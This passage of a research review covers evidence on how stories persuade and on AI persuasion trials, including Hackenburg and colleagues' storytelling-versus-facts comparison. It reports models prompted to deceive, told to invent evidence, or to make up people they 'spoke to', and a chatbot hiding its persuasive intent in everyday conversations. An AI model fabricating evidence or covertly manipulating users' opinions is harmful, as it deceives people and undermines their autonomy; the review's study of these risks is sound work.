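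It would take 362 unpublished studies with no effect to make the correlation for beliefs statistically non-significant, and 127 to do the same for critical thoughts. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to account for the correlations entirely, though it could still have inflated them.

The average correlation also varied by questionnaire, from 0.34 in studies using Green and Brock's Transportation Scale to 0.56 for the five results from other scales. Most of the studies using other scales first asked people about their emotions in positively worded questions, which may have put them in a good mood before they rated their absorption. When van Laer and colleagues left out emotional responses, the gap disappeared.

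Transportation correlated with several things a writer controls: a plot that readers could picture (0.29), lifelike events (0.27) and characters they could identify with (0.20). Among readers' characteristics, it correlated most strongly with a general tendency to become absorbed in stories (0.30) and attention to the story (0.29), followed by familiarity with the story's subject (0.21). Women reported slightly more absorption than men (0.15). Age made no difference, but many of the studies did not report it, and a third had samples with an average age of 18 to 22, so age varied little.

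Oschatz and Marker tested whether transportation, or absorption in a message, explains why stories persuade more than plain messages. They ran a mediation analysis on the studies in their sample that had measured it. Stories absorbed people more than plain messages did (a path coefficient of 0.21), but more absorbed people were only slightly more persuaded once the type of message was held constant (0.05). The indirect effect through transportation was only 0.01, compared with a direct effect of 0.13. The analysis had little statistical power, and people can report being transported by a leaflet for reasons unrelated to its persuasiveness. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that stories persuade more than plain messages mainly because they absorb people. Ratcliff and Sun examined another possible explanation, lower resistance, in their 2020 meta-analysis.

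### When effects are larger or smaller

A moderator is a factor that makes an effect larger or smaller. Meta-analysts look for moderators by sorting studies into groups and comparing the groups' average effects. The groups usually differ in other ways too, because studies aren't assigned to them at random, and this may be why the meta-analyses so often contradict each other.

Whether print stories persuade less than audio and video ones matters for AI-written stories, which are usually text. Shen and colleagues found a significant effect for audio and video stories (r = 0.086) and a non-significant one for print (r = 0.048), and concluded that print stories did not appear to be effective. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). Oschatz and Marker found a larger immediate advantage for print stories (0.23) than for audiovisual ones (0.08), though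 again the difference was not reliable. Neither meta-analysis gives good grounds for thinking that text is the weaker medium.

Length may matter more. The 22 print comparisons in Shen and colleagues' sample used stories of 73 to 1,212 words, and the longer ones tended to have larger effects (a correlation of 0.41, of borderline statistical significance with so few comparisons). Stories of 400 words or more had an average advantage of about 0.14 in d over the comparison messages, and shorter ones about 0.01. A very short story may not give readers enough to become absorbed in. The longer stories may also have contained more information than the comparison messages.

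The story's subject made a clearer difference. Shen and colleagues found that stories had an advantage in promoting screening (r = 0.091) and prevention (0.075) but none in persuading people to stop smoking or drinking (−0.008). The difference between these groups was significant, though only five comparisons concerned quitting. Rahmani and colleagues found somewhat larger effects for stories meant to reduce prejudice than for other stories, but the evidence for a difference was weak (p < 0.10).

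Whether a story is fact or fiction seems to matter little. Braddock and Dillard's results were mixed. Oschatz and Marker found that true stories had a larger advantage (0.11) than fiction (0.08) at later measurements. The difference was statistically significant but small, and only four studies used true stories.

The meta-analyses disagree most about field experiments, in which people encounter the story in roughly everyday conditions. Rahmani and colleagues found effects of 0.32 in laboratories, 0.28 online and 0.11 in the field, where the confidence interval included zero. *The effectiveness of using entertainment education narratives to promote safer sexual behaviors* (Orozco-Olvera, Shen and Cluver, 2019) also found only small effects across ten studies of mass media programmes with 23,476 participants. In a separate meta-analysis, however, Shen and colleagues found a larger advantage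 in the field (r = 0.115) than in the laboratory (0.049). They point out that most of their field studies used stories adapted to the audience's culture or circumstances, and that four of the six used video.

Findings on the sex of the audience are similarly inconsistent. Effects were slightly larger in Shen and colleagues' women-only samples, but not reliably. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of educational entertainment by Shen and Han that found larger effects for men, and also when people saw the material more than once. Most experiments on stories do not test repeated exposure.

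### Whether the effects last

Most persuasive messages lose their effect over time. In 2007 Appel and Richter reported an exception in *Persuasive effects of fictional narratives increase over time*. People's beliefs had moved further towards a fictional story two weeks after reading it than immediately afterwards. Psychologists call this pattern a sleeper effect. The classic explanation is that people at first discount a message because of its source, then forget the source but remember the content. This would fit fiction well, since readers have a reason to discount the claims of a story they know is invented. Van Laer and colleagues suggest instead that people gradually absorb the story's way of describing the world, or that they remember stories differently from other information. They add that the effect needs more testing.

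Oschatz and Marker provided a test of whether stories gain strength over time while arguments fade. Their 14 studies, including Appel and Richter's experiment, all compared a story with a non-narrative message immediately and again 1 to 180 days later. If stories gain strength while arguments fade, the story's advantage should have grown. It was 0.14 at first and 0.16 later, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). For fiction alone, the advantage was 0.07 at first and 0.08 later.

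Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage persists for up to six months, but one of their results makes this less certain. They tested whether studies with longer delays found smaller advantages, and report a slope of −0.002 per day, which they describe as close to zero. Over 60 days, however, that slope adds up to a drop of 0.12, which is most of the advantage. This suggests that the advantage shrinks over time, although other differences between the studies could have produced the slope. Oschatz and Marker found no evidence of publication bias in the delayed results (p = 0.30), but a test with 14 studies can easily miss it.

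A story's advantage can stay the same while its persuasive effect fades. If Marta's story moves readers by 8 points and a leaflet by 5, and both lose 4 points over the next two months, the story is still 3 points ahead but has lost half its effect.

Rahmani and colleagues have better evidence on how long the effect of the story itself lasts. On average, effects measured after more than a day (0.20) were not significantly smaller than immediate ones (0.27), and some of the delayed measurements came months or even years later. But the immediate and delayed results came largely from different kinds of study. Online experiments, for example, almost never followed people up. Rahmani and colleagues also looked at studies that had measured the same outcomes both soon after exposure and much later, and almost all of these showed a decline.

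The growth in effect that Appel and Richter reported has not held up as a general rule. It may still occur with some stories, particularly those that readers have a strong reason to distrust at first. More often, part of the effect fades and part is still measurable weeks later.

### What these averages offer an evaluation of AI stories

Based on these averages, an evaluator can roughly expect an AI-written story to change minds with a d of 0.2 to 0.35 compared with an unrelated text, and about 0.13 compared with an argument that has the same content. A study needs many more readers to detect the smaller effect. For beliefs, the story may have no advantage over an argument.

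The moderators are less helpful because few of them have consistent effects across meta-analyses. It is sensible to avoid very short stories, test more than one topic, and expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. The correlates of absorption that van Laer and colleagues identified are also worth measuring, since a model can easily write versions of a story that differ in how vivid the scenes are or how lifelike the events are.

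The averages cannot predict how persuasive a model's stories will be, because people wrote the stories tested and researchers seldom picked them at random. Some researchers used existing films and programmes. Rahmani and colleagues observe that these researchers start from the story and then choose outcomes it might affect. Someone who studies a well-known film about schizophrenia will ask about attitudes to mental illness, where the film has the best chance of making a difference. Other researchers tested dramas that health organisations had commissioned for a purpose, often with professional writers and actors. The existing stories and the commissioned dramas had almost identical average effects (0.24 and 0.23), but they covered different subjects in different settings, so how a story is chosen may still matter.

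In an AI evaluation, the evaluator would normally choose a position first, have the model write stories to support it, and count the weak stories along with the good ones. An average effect of 0.15 could then mean that the model writes less persuasively than people do, or that the average includes weak stories that would otherwise have been discarded. A campaigner using the same model could generate fifty drafts and publish only the best, which might have a much larger effect than the model's average. To separate the quality of the writing from the effect of selection, the evaluator needs human writers who work to the same brief, with the same rules for which stories go into the experiment.

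The meta-analyses also do not cover how people come to read a story. In Rahmani and colleagues' sample, no experiment that compared a story with a plain message let people choose whether to receive it. Participants in several studies enjoyed the story more than the plain message, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be the audience they attract, including people who would avoid an argument against their own views. An experiment that assigns everyone a text to read cannot detect that advantage, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

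## Whether people resist stories less than arguments

A common explanation for why stories persuade is that people resist them less than arguments. People defend their opinions when they notice an attempt to change those opinions. A story looks like entertainment or news, so readers are less likely to notice the attempt, and it keeps their attention on characters and events. They should therefore think of fewer objections than they would to an argument, and feel less pressure to agree.

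The premise that people resist persuasion is sound, at least for forceful messages. Reactance is the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to decide. A resident who reads "You must vote to save Mill Street" may lean towards closing the hospital to assert that the choice is theirs. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that forceful language of this kind produced more reactance than milder language (r = 0.20, or a d of about 0.41). This does not establish that people resist every message they recognise as persuasive, because a leaflet can make its purpose obvious and still be polite.

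### The entertainment overcoming resistance model

The communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé proposed the entertainment overcoming resistance model in 2008 to explain how television drama might influence people who reject ordinary health advice. The extended elaboration likelihood model deals mainly with counterarguing, but Moyer-Gusé added other obstacles, including reactance, avoidance of unwelcome messages, mistaken ideas about what other people do, and the feeling that bad things happen only to others (perceived invulnerability).

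Under the model, different features of stories should reduce these different obstacles. Viewers often form a friend-like bond with a character, which researchers call parasocial interaction, and they should feel less pressure from a friend than from an authority. Viewers who identify with a character in trouble should find it harder to believe they are safe from the same trouble.

In *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program*, Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010) ran an early test of these predictions. They had 367 American students, 77% of them women, watch one of two half-hour programmes about teenage pregnancy. One was an episode of the teen drama *The OC* in which a character learns that his former girlfriend is pregnant and that he is probably the father. The other, made by a campaign against teenage pregnancy, was a news feature with interviews of real teenage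 parents. The students answered questions at least two days before watching, immediately afterwards, and two weeks later.

The table gives the results for students who watched the drama. Each number is the estimated change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the feature is one standard deviation higher and the model's other features stay the same.

| Kind of resistance | What should affect it | Estimated link | As predicted? |
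|---|---|---|---|
| Counterarguing | Transportation | 0.20 | No, more counterarguing |
| Counterarguing | Identification | −0.18 | Yes |
| Reactance | Noticing an intent to persuade | 0.17 | Yes |
| Reactance | Parasocial interaction | −0.21 | Yes |
| Perceived vulnerability | Identification | 0.14 at once (not significant), 0.26 two weeks later | Only after a delay |
| Perceived vulnerability | Similarity to the characters | −0.15 at once, −0.08 later (neither significant) | No |

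The experiment is only weak evidence that identification reduces counterarguing and that transportation increases it. Taken separately, transportation correlated with counterarguing at 0.09 and identification at −0.07, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. The larger numbers appear only when the analysis includes both measures, which overlap heavily (they correlate at 0.59).

The drama also had mixed effects on intentions to use birth control. Women's intentions rose from 6.09 to 6.23 on a seven-point scale, about a tenth of a standard deviation, while men's fell.

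### Whether hiding the intent helps

The persuasive purpose of a story does seem harder to notice. On a scale from 1 (the programme aimed to entertain) to 7 (it aimed to persuade), drama viewers averaged 2.75 and news viewers 6.29. The scale treats entertainment and persuasion as opposites, so viewers who thought the episode aimed to do both had no good answer, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations.

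It is less clear how much the concealment achieves. Among drama viewers, those who noticed more persuasive intent reported more reactance, and those with more reactance had weaker intentions to use birth control (a coefficient of −0.16). Suppose that both links are causal and hold across the whole gap between the two programmes, which is 2.3 standard deviations of the drama viewers' ratings. Concealment would then have strengthened intentions by

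2.3 × 0.17 × 0.16 ≈ 0.06

standard deviations. That would be about half of the average advantage of stories over plain messages, on generous assumptions.

Hiding the intent to persuade may also carry a risk. Among news viewers, noticing that intent had no reliable link with reactance. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi suggest that people may resent a hidden attempt that they discover more than an open one. Their data are not enough to confirm this, because most news viewers rated their programme close to the persuasive end of the scale, which left less variation in which to detect a link. Also, a link that is significant in one group but not in the other does not establish that the two groups differ.

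### What a counterarguing score measures

Researchers measure counterarguing in several ways. Green and Brock first asked readers to list their thoughts (thought listing) and then to circle false notes. Most recent studies use rating scales instead. Students in the *OC* experiment rated four statements from 1 to 5, including one about thinking of ways they disagreed with the programme and one about looking for flaws in how it presented information.

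A low score on such a scale could mean that the story overcame the reader's resistance or that the reader agreed from the start. A resident who already wants to keep the hospital has no reason to argue with Marta's story.

The data in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) suggest that overlap between measures of counterarguing and measures of persuasion is a serious problem. Counterarguing and support for childcare policies correlated at −0.66 and −0.72 in two groups of people, and at −0.88 among state legislators. Given the random error in both questionnaires, the strongest correlation that could have been observed among the legislators was about −0.94, so the counterarguing scale was measuring almost the same thing as opposition to the policies.

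Another possibility is that absorbed readers are too distracted to evaluate anything, including good reasons. In the experiments in *Strategic Storytelling*, embedding facts in a story made weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less persuasive, which is consistent with distraction. If stories reduced only people's objections, the strong facts should not have become less persuasive. Distraction has much the same effect on ordinary arguments, so people could raise fewer counterarguments without stories having any special effect.

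Finally, the reader may have found no claim to argue with. Marta's story never mentions closure, so someone who reads it as a story about a father and daughter has no objection to the case for the hospital but is no more convinced of it. An argument's stated conclusion gives every reader the same claim to dispute. Comparing the two scores therefore has a built-in bias towards the story, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

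High scores are ambiguous too. A viewer who thinks Theresa is making a terrible mistake may report disagreeing with the programme because the drama has drawn them in. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi offer this as one explanation for their unexpected result on transportation, and recommend asking people what they were arguing with. Reactance is hard to measure for a similar reason. Researchers usually measure it partly through anger, but viewers of a drama may be angry with a character or on a character's behalf. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi therefore dropped their questions about anger and kept only those about feeling pressured.

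### How much less people resist stories

*Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) is a two-part meta-analysis. One part covers nine experiments that compared how much people resisted stories and non-narrative messages. Across 15 results, people resisted the stories less (d = −0.21).

The other part found that people who were more engaged in a story resisted it only slightly less. The average correlation was −0.13 across 63 results from 25 studies, so engagement accounts for less than 2% of the variation in resistance. The correlation varied with the story's genre, length and medium. Like other correlations between engagement and its supposed effects, it could arise because people who already agree with a story find it easier to enjoy.

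A difference of 0.21 is about half as large as the effect of forceful language on reactance. The two figures come from different studies and cover somewhat different kinds of resistance, but they suggest that softening the wording of a leaflet might reduce residents' resistance as much as turning it into a story would, and take less work.

It is also unclear how much extra persuasion a drop of 0.21 in resistance produces. If support falls by 0.66 standard deviations for each standard deviation of counterarguing, as the lowest correlation in Xu and colleagues' data would imply, the drop would add 0.14 standard deviations of support, enough to account for the whole average advantage of stories over plain messages. If support falls by only 0.07, as Moyer-Gusé and Nabi estimated for birth control intentions, the drop would add less than 0.02. The higher estimate is almost certainly too high,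 because Xu and colleagues' counterarguing scale partly measured opposition that people had before reading.

The average also includes experiments in which stories met more resistance than arguments. Xu and colleagues tested the same two texts on all three of their groups. The 671-word story followed Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who cannot find good, affordable childcare. The other text, at 521 words, argued for investing in childcare and had no characters.

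| Group | People analysed | Counterarguing against the story, compared with the plain text | Transportation, compared with the plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, roughly matched to the population | 1,747 | More (d = 0.16) | Less (d = 0.12) |
| State legislators | 297 | More (d = 0.32) | No difference |
| Users of Prolific, a website for recruiting participants | 500 | No reliable difference (d = 0.07) | More (d = 0.34) |

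Only the Prolific group responded much as theory predicts, and researchers most often test stories on groups like it. The legislators were less willing to campaign for the policies after reading the story than after reading the plain text, apparently because of Republicans who already opposed the policies. They were deciding on childcare spending in their own states at the time, so they had the knowledge and motive to object. The story may also have provoked them because it described Alisha and Jason's difficulties and then explained how particular policies would help, and arguing this openly removes much of a story's supposed protection against objections.

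Among the general public, the story drew more counterarguing and less absorption than the plain text, yet it won more support from people who had started out opposed. A lack of objections therefore doesn't explain why it persuaded them. All these results call for caution because the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a text, which removed a third of the general public group. If the two texts put off different kinds of reader, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

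Stories may also be worse at reaching people who disagree with them. The model predicts that entertainment will overcome avoidance, and Rahmani and colleagues likewise suggested that stories might attract people who would avoid an argument. But Wimmer and colleagues (2026), who studied people's preference for reading texts that agree with them, conclude that texts that challenge people's beliefs may do better as plain explanations than as narratives. In one of their experiments, with 220 people, those who chose a story were more likely to give emotional experience as their reason, while those who chose an expository text wanted comprehensive information. A reader looking for an emotional experience has little reason to pick a story whose message they expect to dislike.

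### Stories that fail to persuade

*These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018), which reports the *X-Files* experiments mentioned earlier, found no increase in conspiracy beliefs after people watched an episode, either in the first experiment, with 78 people, or in the second, with 166. Conspiracy thrillers seem likely to persuade, since they are popular and make a hidden plot feel real. The 44-minute episode includes concealed contact with aliens, the murder of witnesses, mass surveillance and an elite plotting to rule the world. Viewers rated statements such as the claim that Western governments will commit assassinations to protect secrets. A Bayesian analysis of both experiments together, which compared the evidence for no effect with the evidence for a positive one, strongly favoured no effect.

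Adornetti's objection that the groups may have differed beforehand is weaker for the second experiment, which was larger. A better reason for caution is that stories usually have small effects, averaging 0.24 standard deviations in Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis. Even a single experiment with all 244 people, split into equal groups, would have detected an effect of that size slightly less than half the time. The result is therefore strong evidence against a large effect but only moderate evidence against a typical one.

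Nera and colleagues did not measure counterarguing, so their result also doesn't show that viewers resisted the episode. Viewers may have enjoyed the plot without treating it as information about real governments. People with a more conspiratorial outlook enjoyed the episode more, and in the second experiment this was because they found it more plausible and consistent. Such fiction may mostly entertain people who already hold the beliefs it contains.

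Other controversial stories have changed minds. Nera and colleagues describe an experiment in which an episode of *Law and Order* increased support for the death penalty and removed the usual link between that support and viewers' politics. In the same experiment, a film sympathetic to gay marriage had no such effect. The experimenters thought the intense public debate about gay marriage at the time had made people harder to persuade.

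Knowing a subject well might protect people in a similar way. In 1997 the psychologists Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis had students read stories whose characters made false or unsupported claims, for instance that mental illness is contagious. Some stories took place at the students' own university and some at another. Students became more inclined to accept the claims only when the story took place at the other university. This suggested that readers scrutinise a story when they know its setting.

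*Fictional narratives change beliefs* (Wheeler, Green and Brock, 1999) reports three exact replications of the experiment. In each, students again accepted claims that the characters made, but the setting made no difference. The finding that readers accept unsupported claims from fiction is therefore more dependable than the finding that the setting matters. Residents who know Mill Street well may be just as open to a false claim in a story about it as people who have never been there.

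### Which defences work on stories

The simplest defence is to warn people that a story may contain mistakes. The psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested this in 2006 by giving students stories with errors about well-known facts, then a general knowledge quiz. Students who had been warned repeated the errors as often as those who had not. Making the stories easier to read, which should have left more attention for checking, did not help either. Having students press a key whenever they spotted an error reduced the number they later repeated, but did not eliminate them.

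Readers can evidently check a story, but they seem to do so only when something keeps reminding them. These facts mattered little to the plot, however. A warning might work better against a story's central message, which readers have more reason to think about.

Warnings have worked better against false claims that are made openly. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) recommends prebunking, a form of inoculation against misinformation. People see a weakened version of a misleading claim and have a chance to argue against it, which helps them reject the full version later. The method depends on knowing which claim is coming, which is easy with "closing Mill Street will save money" but much harder with Marta's story.

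An inoculation against stories would probably have to target the technique, by teaching people that one vivid case doesn't show how common such cases are. There is little evidence on whether this works. The research Adornetti mentions is instead about using stories to protect people against conspiracy theories.

Disclosing persuasive intent more directly counters the concealment that stories rely on. If noticing intent caused reactance in the *OC* experiment, telling readers that a campaign commissioned a story should make it less persuasive. Disclosure might also weaken a story more than an argument, because readers of an argument already know its purpose. A proper test would give everyone the same story and disclose its purpose to a random half. Labelling a story as AI-written is a different kind of disclosure, since it identifies the writer but not the purpose.

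Correcting false factual claims afterwards works reasonably well, but Lee and Albarracín note that part of the original influence usually remains. Their explanation is that people build a causal account of what happened and will keep a complete but false account rather than accept one with a gap. An effective correction therefore has to supply a replacement explanation.

On this view, stories should be especially hard to correct because they are already causal accounts. Lee and Albarracín describe an experiment in which people read case studies suggesting that a taste for risk makes someone a better firefighter. They still believed this after learning that the researchers had invented the cases, particularly if they had earlier explained to themselves why it might be true. Readers do a similar kind of explaining when they work out a story's point for themselves.

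Fiction is also hard to correct, because its readers already know that the events never happened, so telling them that Marta doesn't exist corrects nothing. A useful correction would have to state the belief the story encouraged and give the evidence against it, such as figures on how many patients arrive with minutes to spare.

Putting a correction into a story does not seem to make it more effective. *You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) compared narrative with non-narrative corrections and found them equally effective, even for controversial claims, where lower resistance to stories should have given the narrative versions an advantage.

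### Weaker, different or harder to measure

People report resisting stories slightly less than other messages, but some of that difference probably comes from the questionnaires, which ask about disagreement with a message that many stories never state. There is better evidence that people resist stories in different ways. In *Let Me Think about It*, Valli and Nai (2022) distinguish eight strategies that people use to resist political persuasion, and complain that researchers often reduce them all to counterarguing. Readers can also reject a story because they find its characters unbelievable or its ending corny, without ever considering the position it promotes.

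Readers' judgements of whether a story is realistic are a poor filter for false beliefs, because they depend on how well the story is written rather than on whether its message is true. A skilled writer can make a story seem realistic while misrepresenting how common something is, and the experiments on errors in fiction suggest that few readers will check.

Researchers could find out how much of the remaining difference is real by giving story readers and argument readers the same explicit statement afterwards, for example that the town should keep its hospital, and asking both groups for objections. If the story readers object just as much as the argument readers, the story only postponed their resistance. If they object less, and this holds even for those who opposed keeping the hospital beforehand, the story weakened their resistance.

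## What AI persuasion evaluations test, and how storytelling fared against facts

Evaluations of AI persuasion rarely involve stories. The largest trial so far is an exception, because some of its models were told to persuade through storytelling. They did no better than models simply told to be persuasive, and worse than models told to use facts.

### What participants see

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, one of the first evaluations of AI persuasion. Participants rated how much they agreed with a claim, read a short argument for it by a person or a model, and rated the claim again. The researchers prompted the models to make a compelling case, write as an expert, reason logically, or deceive, but never to tell a story.

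In OpenAI's test from the same period, models wrote replies to people's posts on the ChangeMyView forum. Human raters judged how persuasive these replies seemed compared with replies by forum users, but the test didn't measure whether the raters changed their own minds. A model could have answered with an anecdote, though the task didn't require one.

Later researchers turned to longer exchanges. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, list studies of debates, propaganda, political communication and conspiracy theories, and point out that the model in such studies deliberately tries to persuade. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot hid its attempts to persuade in everyday conversations, but it still used arguments.

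A model free to choose its own method will probably argue too. Poungpeth and colleagues simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions posted on Reddit, and used one of those models to label the persuasive techniques. About 69% of the models' messages contained an appeal to logic when the models had no instruction to persuade, and 77% did when they had one, compared with 23% of 372 popular human replies to the same posts. People were more likely than the models to appeal to negative emotions (by 10 percentage points) and to cite the experience of someone who was not an expert (by 8).

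The comparison is rough, because a forum comment and a chatbot's message are different kinds of text, and the users in the conversations were simulated. No one measured whether these techniques changed opinions. Still, the pattern suggests that a model told to "be persuasive" tends to argue, so an evaluator who wants to measure how well it persuades with stories has to ask for stories.

### How the largest trial worked

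Hackenburg and colleagues asked AI models for stories. They ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 with adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific. The studies had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part more than once, so the number of different people was 42,357.

Each participant received one of 707 political issues at random, such as whether the UK should lift its two-child cap on benefits or whether the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. Participants rated their agreement with a position on the issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked with one of 19 models for two to ten turns and rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most people in the control group also talked with a model, but about a non-political topic, such as pets or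 phones.

The researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt told it to lead with facts, evidence and research findings that the person was unlikely to know. Other prompts had the model point to what other people think (norms), appeal to the person's moral values (moral reframing), draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or use the rhetoric of a professional advocate (debate). A combined prompt described all of these strategies, along with storytelling, and let the model mix them.

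Under the storytelling prompt, the model had to open with a short, sympathetic story about someone it had recently spoken to online. The model also had to include emotional details, invite the user to share similar experiences, connect the story to broader themes, work in relevant facts, and end with a story about a better future. If the issue had been the Mill Street hospital, the model might have begun with a woman it claimed to have spoken to, whose father had survived a stroke, then asked whether the user had ever needed an ambulance and explained why the town should keep the hospital.

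### Storytelling against facts

About 9,700 conversations used the storytelling prompt and about 10,000 used the basic one. The storytelling conversations were 0.02 points less persuasive on the 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.23, which implies a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.43. The instruction to tell stories therefore made almost no difference on average.

The table gives the results for all the strategies. The intervals come from the published estimates and standard errors. The last column covers the third study, which tested the most recent models.

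| Strategy | Difference from the basic prompt, in points | 95% confidence interval | Fact-checkable claims per conversation, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 | 21.8 |
| Combined | 1.37 | 0.92 to 1.81 | 12.4 |
| Debate | 1.26 | 0.81 to 1.71 | 12.8 |
| Norms | 0.04 | −0.41 to 0.49 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.47 to 0.43 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.23 to −0.33 | 2.1 |
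| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −1.98 to −1.08 | 2.4 |
| Basic | 0 | – | 4.3 |

The storytelling conversations still persuaded people. The basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points compared with the control group, so storytelling must have moved them by about the same amount. The information prompt moved them by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt. Models that could choose among all the strategies did worse than models that had to stick to information.

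In the meta-analyses, human-written stories beat plain health messages by about 3 points. Here, fact-based conversations beat storytelling ones by 2.3 points, or 0.09 standard deviations assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. This is closer to Allen and Preiss's older finding of a 0.20 standard deviation advantage for statistics.

The average for storytelling hides some variation. People in the first study had two conversations each, so there are four sets of results.

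| Conversations | Storytelling minus basic, in points (95% interval) | Information minus storytelling, in points | Gap expected from the number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first | −0.64 (−1.57 to 0.29) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Study 1, second | 0.75 (−0.02 to 1.53) | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Study 2 | 0.32 (−0.69 to 1.32) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Study 3 | −0.80 (−1.73 to 0.13) | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The four estimates for storytelling against the basic prompt differ by more than chance would usually produce (a standard heterogeneity test gives p ≈ 0.03). Allowing for this variation widens the interval around the average to roughly −0.8 to 0.7 points, so storytelling may have helped slightly with some models and issues and hurt slightly with others. The comparison with information is more consistent, since information was more persuasive than storytelling all four times.

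Dropout does not explain the result. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a condition, and the rate differed somewhat between conditions. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that these people had not changed their minds, the estimate for storytelling was −0.04. The storytelling conversations were not noticeably shorter either. In the main part of the third study, participants sent an average of 5.6 messages in storytelling conversations and 5.5 in information conversations.

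### How much information density explains

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference between strategies to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract these claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more (r = 0.77), and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. Across all conditions in the three studies, including different models and training methods, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effects.

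This fits the gap between information and storytelling well. In the second study, the information conversations contained 9.1 claims and the storytelling conversations 3.5. At 0.30 points per claim, that predicts a difference of about 1.7 points, which matches the observed result. The last column of the table above repeats this calculation for the other conversations. In the third study, the information prompt was less persuasive than its 21.8 claims would predict. So there is no sign that people found the conversations less persuasive because they told stories; the storytelling conversations were about as persuasive as their few facts would suggest, or a little more. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the 0.30 figure comes from a comparison that includes these two strategies.

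Other results are harder to explain by counting claims. In the third study, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.9 points less persuasive. The correlation of 0.77 is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight strategies to compare.

A training method called reward modelling raises a similar doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of several replies would persuade a person most, then sent that reply. With open-source models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points. The rest must have come from something else, such as better-chosen claims or better wording.

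Researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. The information prompt also required the model to choose new and compelling evidence, correct misconceptions and build a logical case, any of which could have made it more persuasive. To isolate the effect of the number of claims, researchers would have to vary that number while keeping the strategy the same.

The count may also miss information that stories convey. Suppose a model describes a man who waited fourteen months for a hip operation. The wait would probably not count as a claim, because nobody can check what happened to an unnamed man, but a reader may still conclude, rightly or wrongly, that waiting lists are long.

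The same limitation affects the accuracy ratings. The information prompt made models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate under that prompt, compared with 78% under the others. But the storytelling prompt told the model to describe a person it had spoken to, and a model with no such person to draw on has to invent one. A fact-check of individual claims would mostly miss this, so the ratings could make storytelling look more honest than it is.

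Making up evidence did not make models that used facts more persuasive. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. It made slightly more inaccurate claims, and the difference in persuasion was −0.73 points (p = 0.16).

### Why this was not a test of fiction

The storytelling condition was a political conversation with some stories in it. Participants had just rated their opinion on the issue and explained it in writing when the model began trying to persuade them of a stated position. This setup lacked much of what might distinguish a story from an argument. Participants were very likely to notice the purpose of the conversation, even though the models were instructed not to reveal it, and they did not have to work out the message for themselves.

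The stories also had to be short. In Shen and colleagues' meta-analysis, printed stories of fewer than 400 words had almost no advantage over plain messages, and an anecdote in a chat message is usually much shorter than that. A participant who has to reply every minute or so has little chance to become absorbed in a story.

In the trial's first and third studies, one group read a persuasive message of about 200 words by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of having a conversation. These messages moved opinions by 6.1 and 6.9 points, and conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive. But the researchers did not vary the strategy for these messages, so the trial did not compare reading an AI-written story with reading an AI-written argument.

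Participants also knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI. This applied to every strategy, so it affects the comparison only if it weakened some strategies more than others. It may well have weakened storytelling most, because a story about "someone I spoke to recently" depends on there being such a person, while a statistic about waiting lists is equally true whoever cites it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that strategies like storytelling are less effective when an AI uses them because people see AI as less empathic. They stress that their results apply to these strategies as their models used them, and do not show that the strategies are less effective in general.

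The trial measured only opinions, which people stated on a scale. This may have favoured information, because Zebregs and colleagues' meta-analysis found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories on intentions. The trial also compared the strategies using answers people gave straight after the conversation. One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, but this figure averages over the strategies, so a lasting advantage for stories could have gone unnoticed.

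The newest models in the trial date from the first half of 2025. Current models may invent more convincing characters, but they may also find better evidence, so the gap between storytelling and information could have shifted in either direction.

These limits matter little to an evaluator who wants to know how far a chatbot can shift opinions in an open political discussion. The information prompt gives the higher estimate, and adding a storytelling prompt would not have raised it. Hackenburg and colleagues selected the combinations of model, prompt and training that they expected to work best, and reached an effect of 15.9 points in conversations that averaged 22.5 claims. The trial is much less useful for predicting how a story that never mentions the issue would affect someone who reads it.

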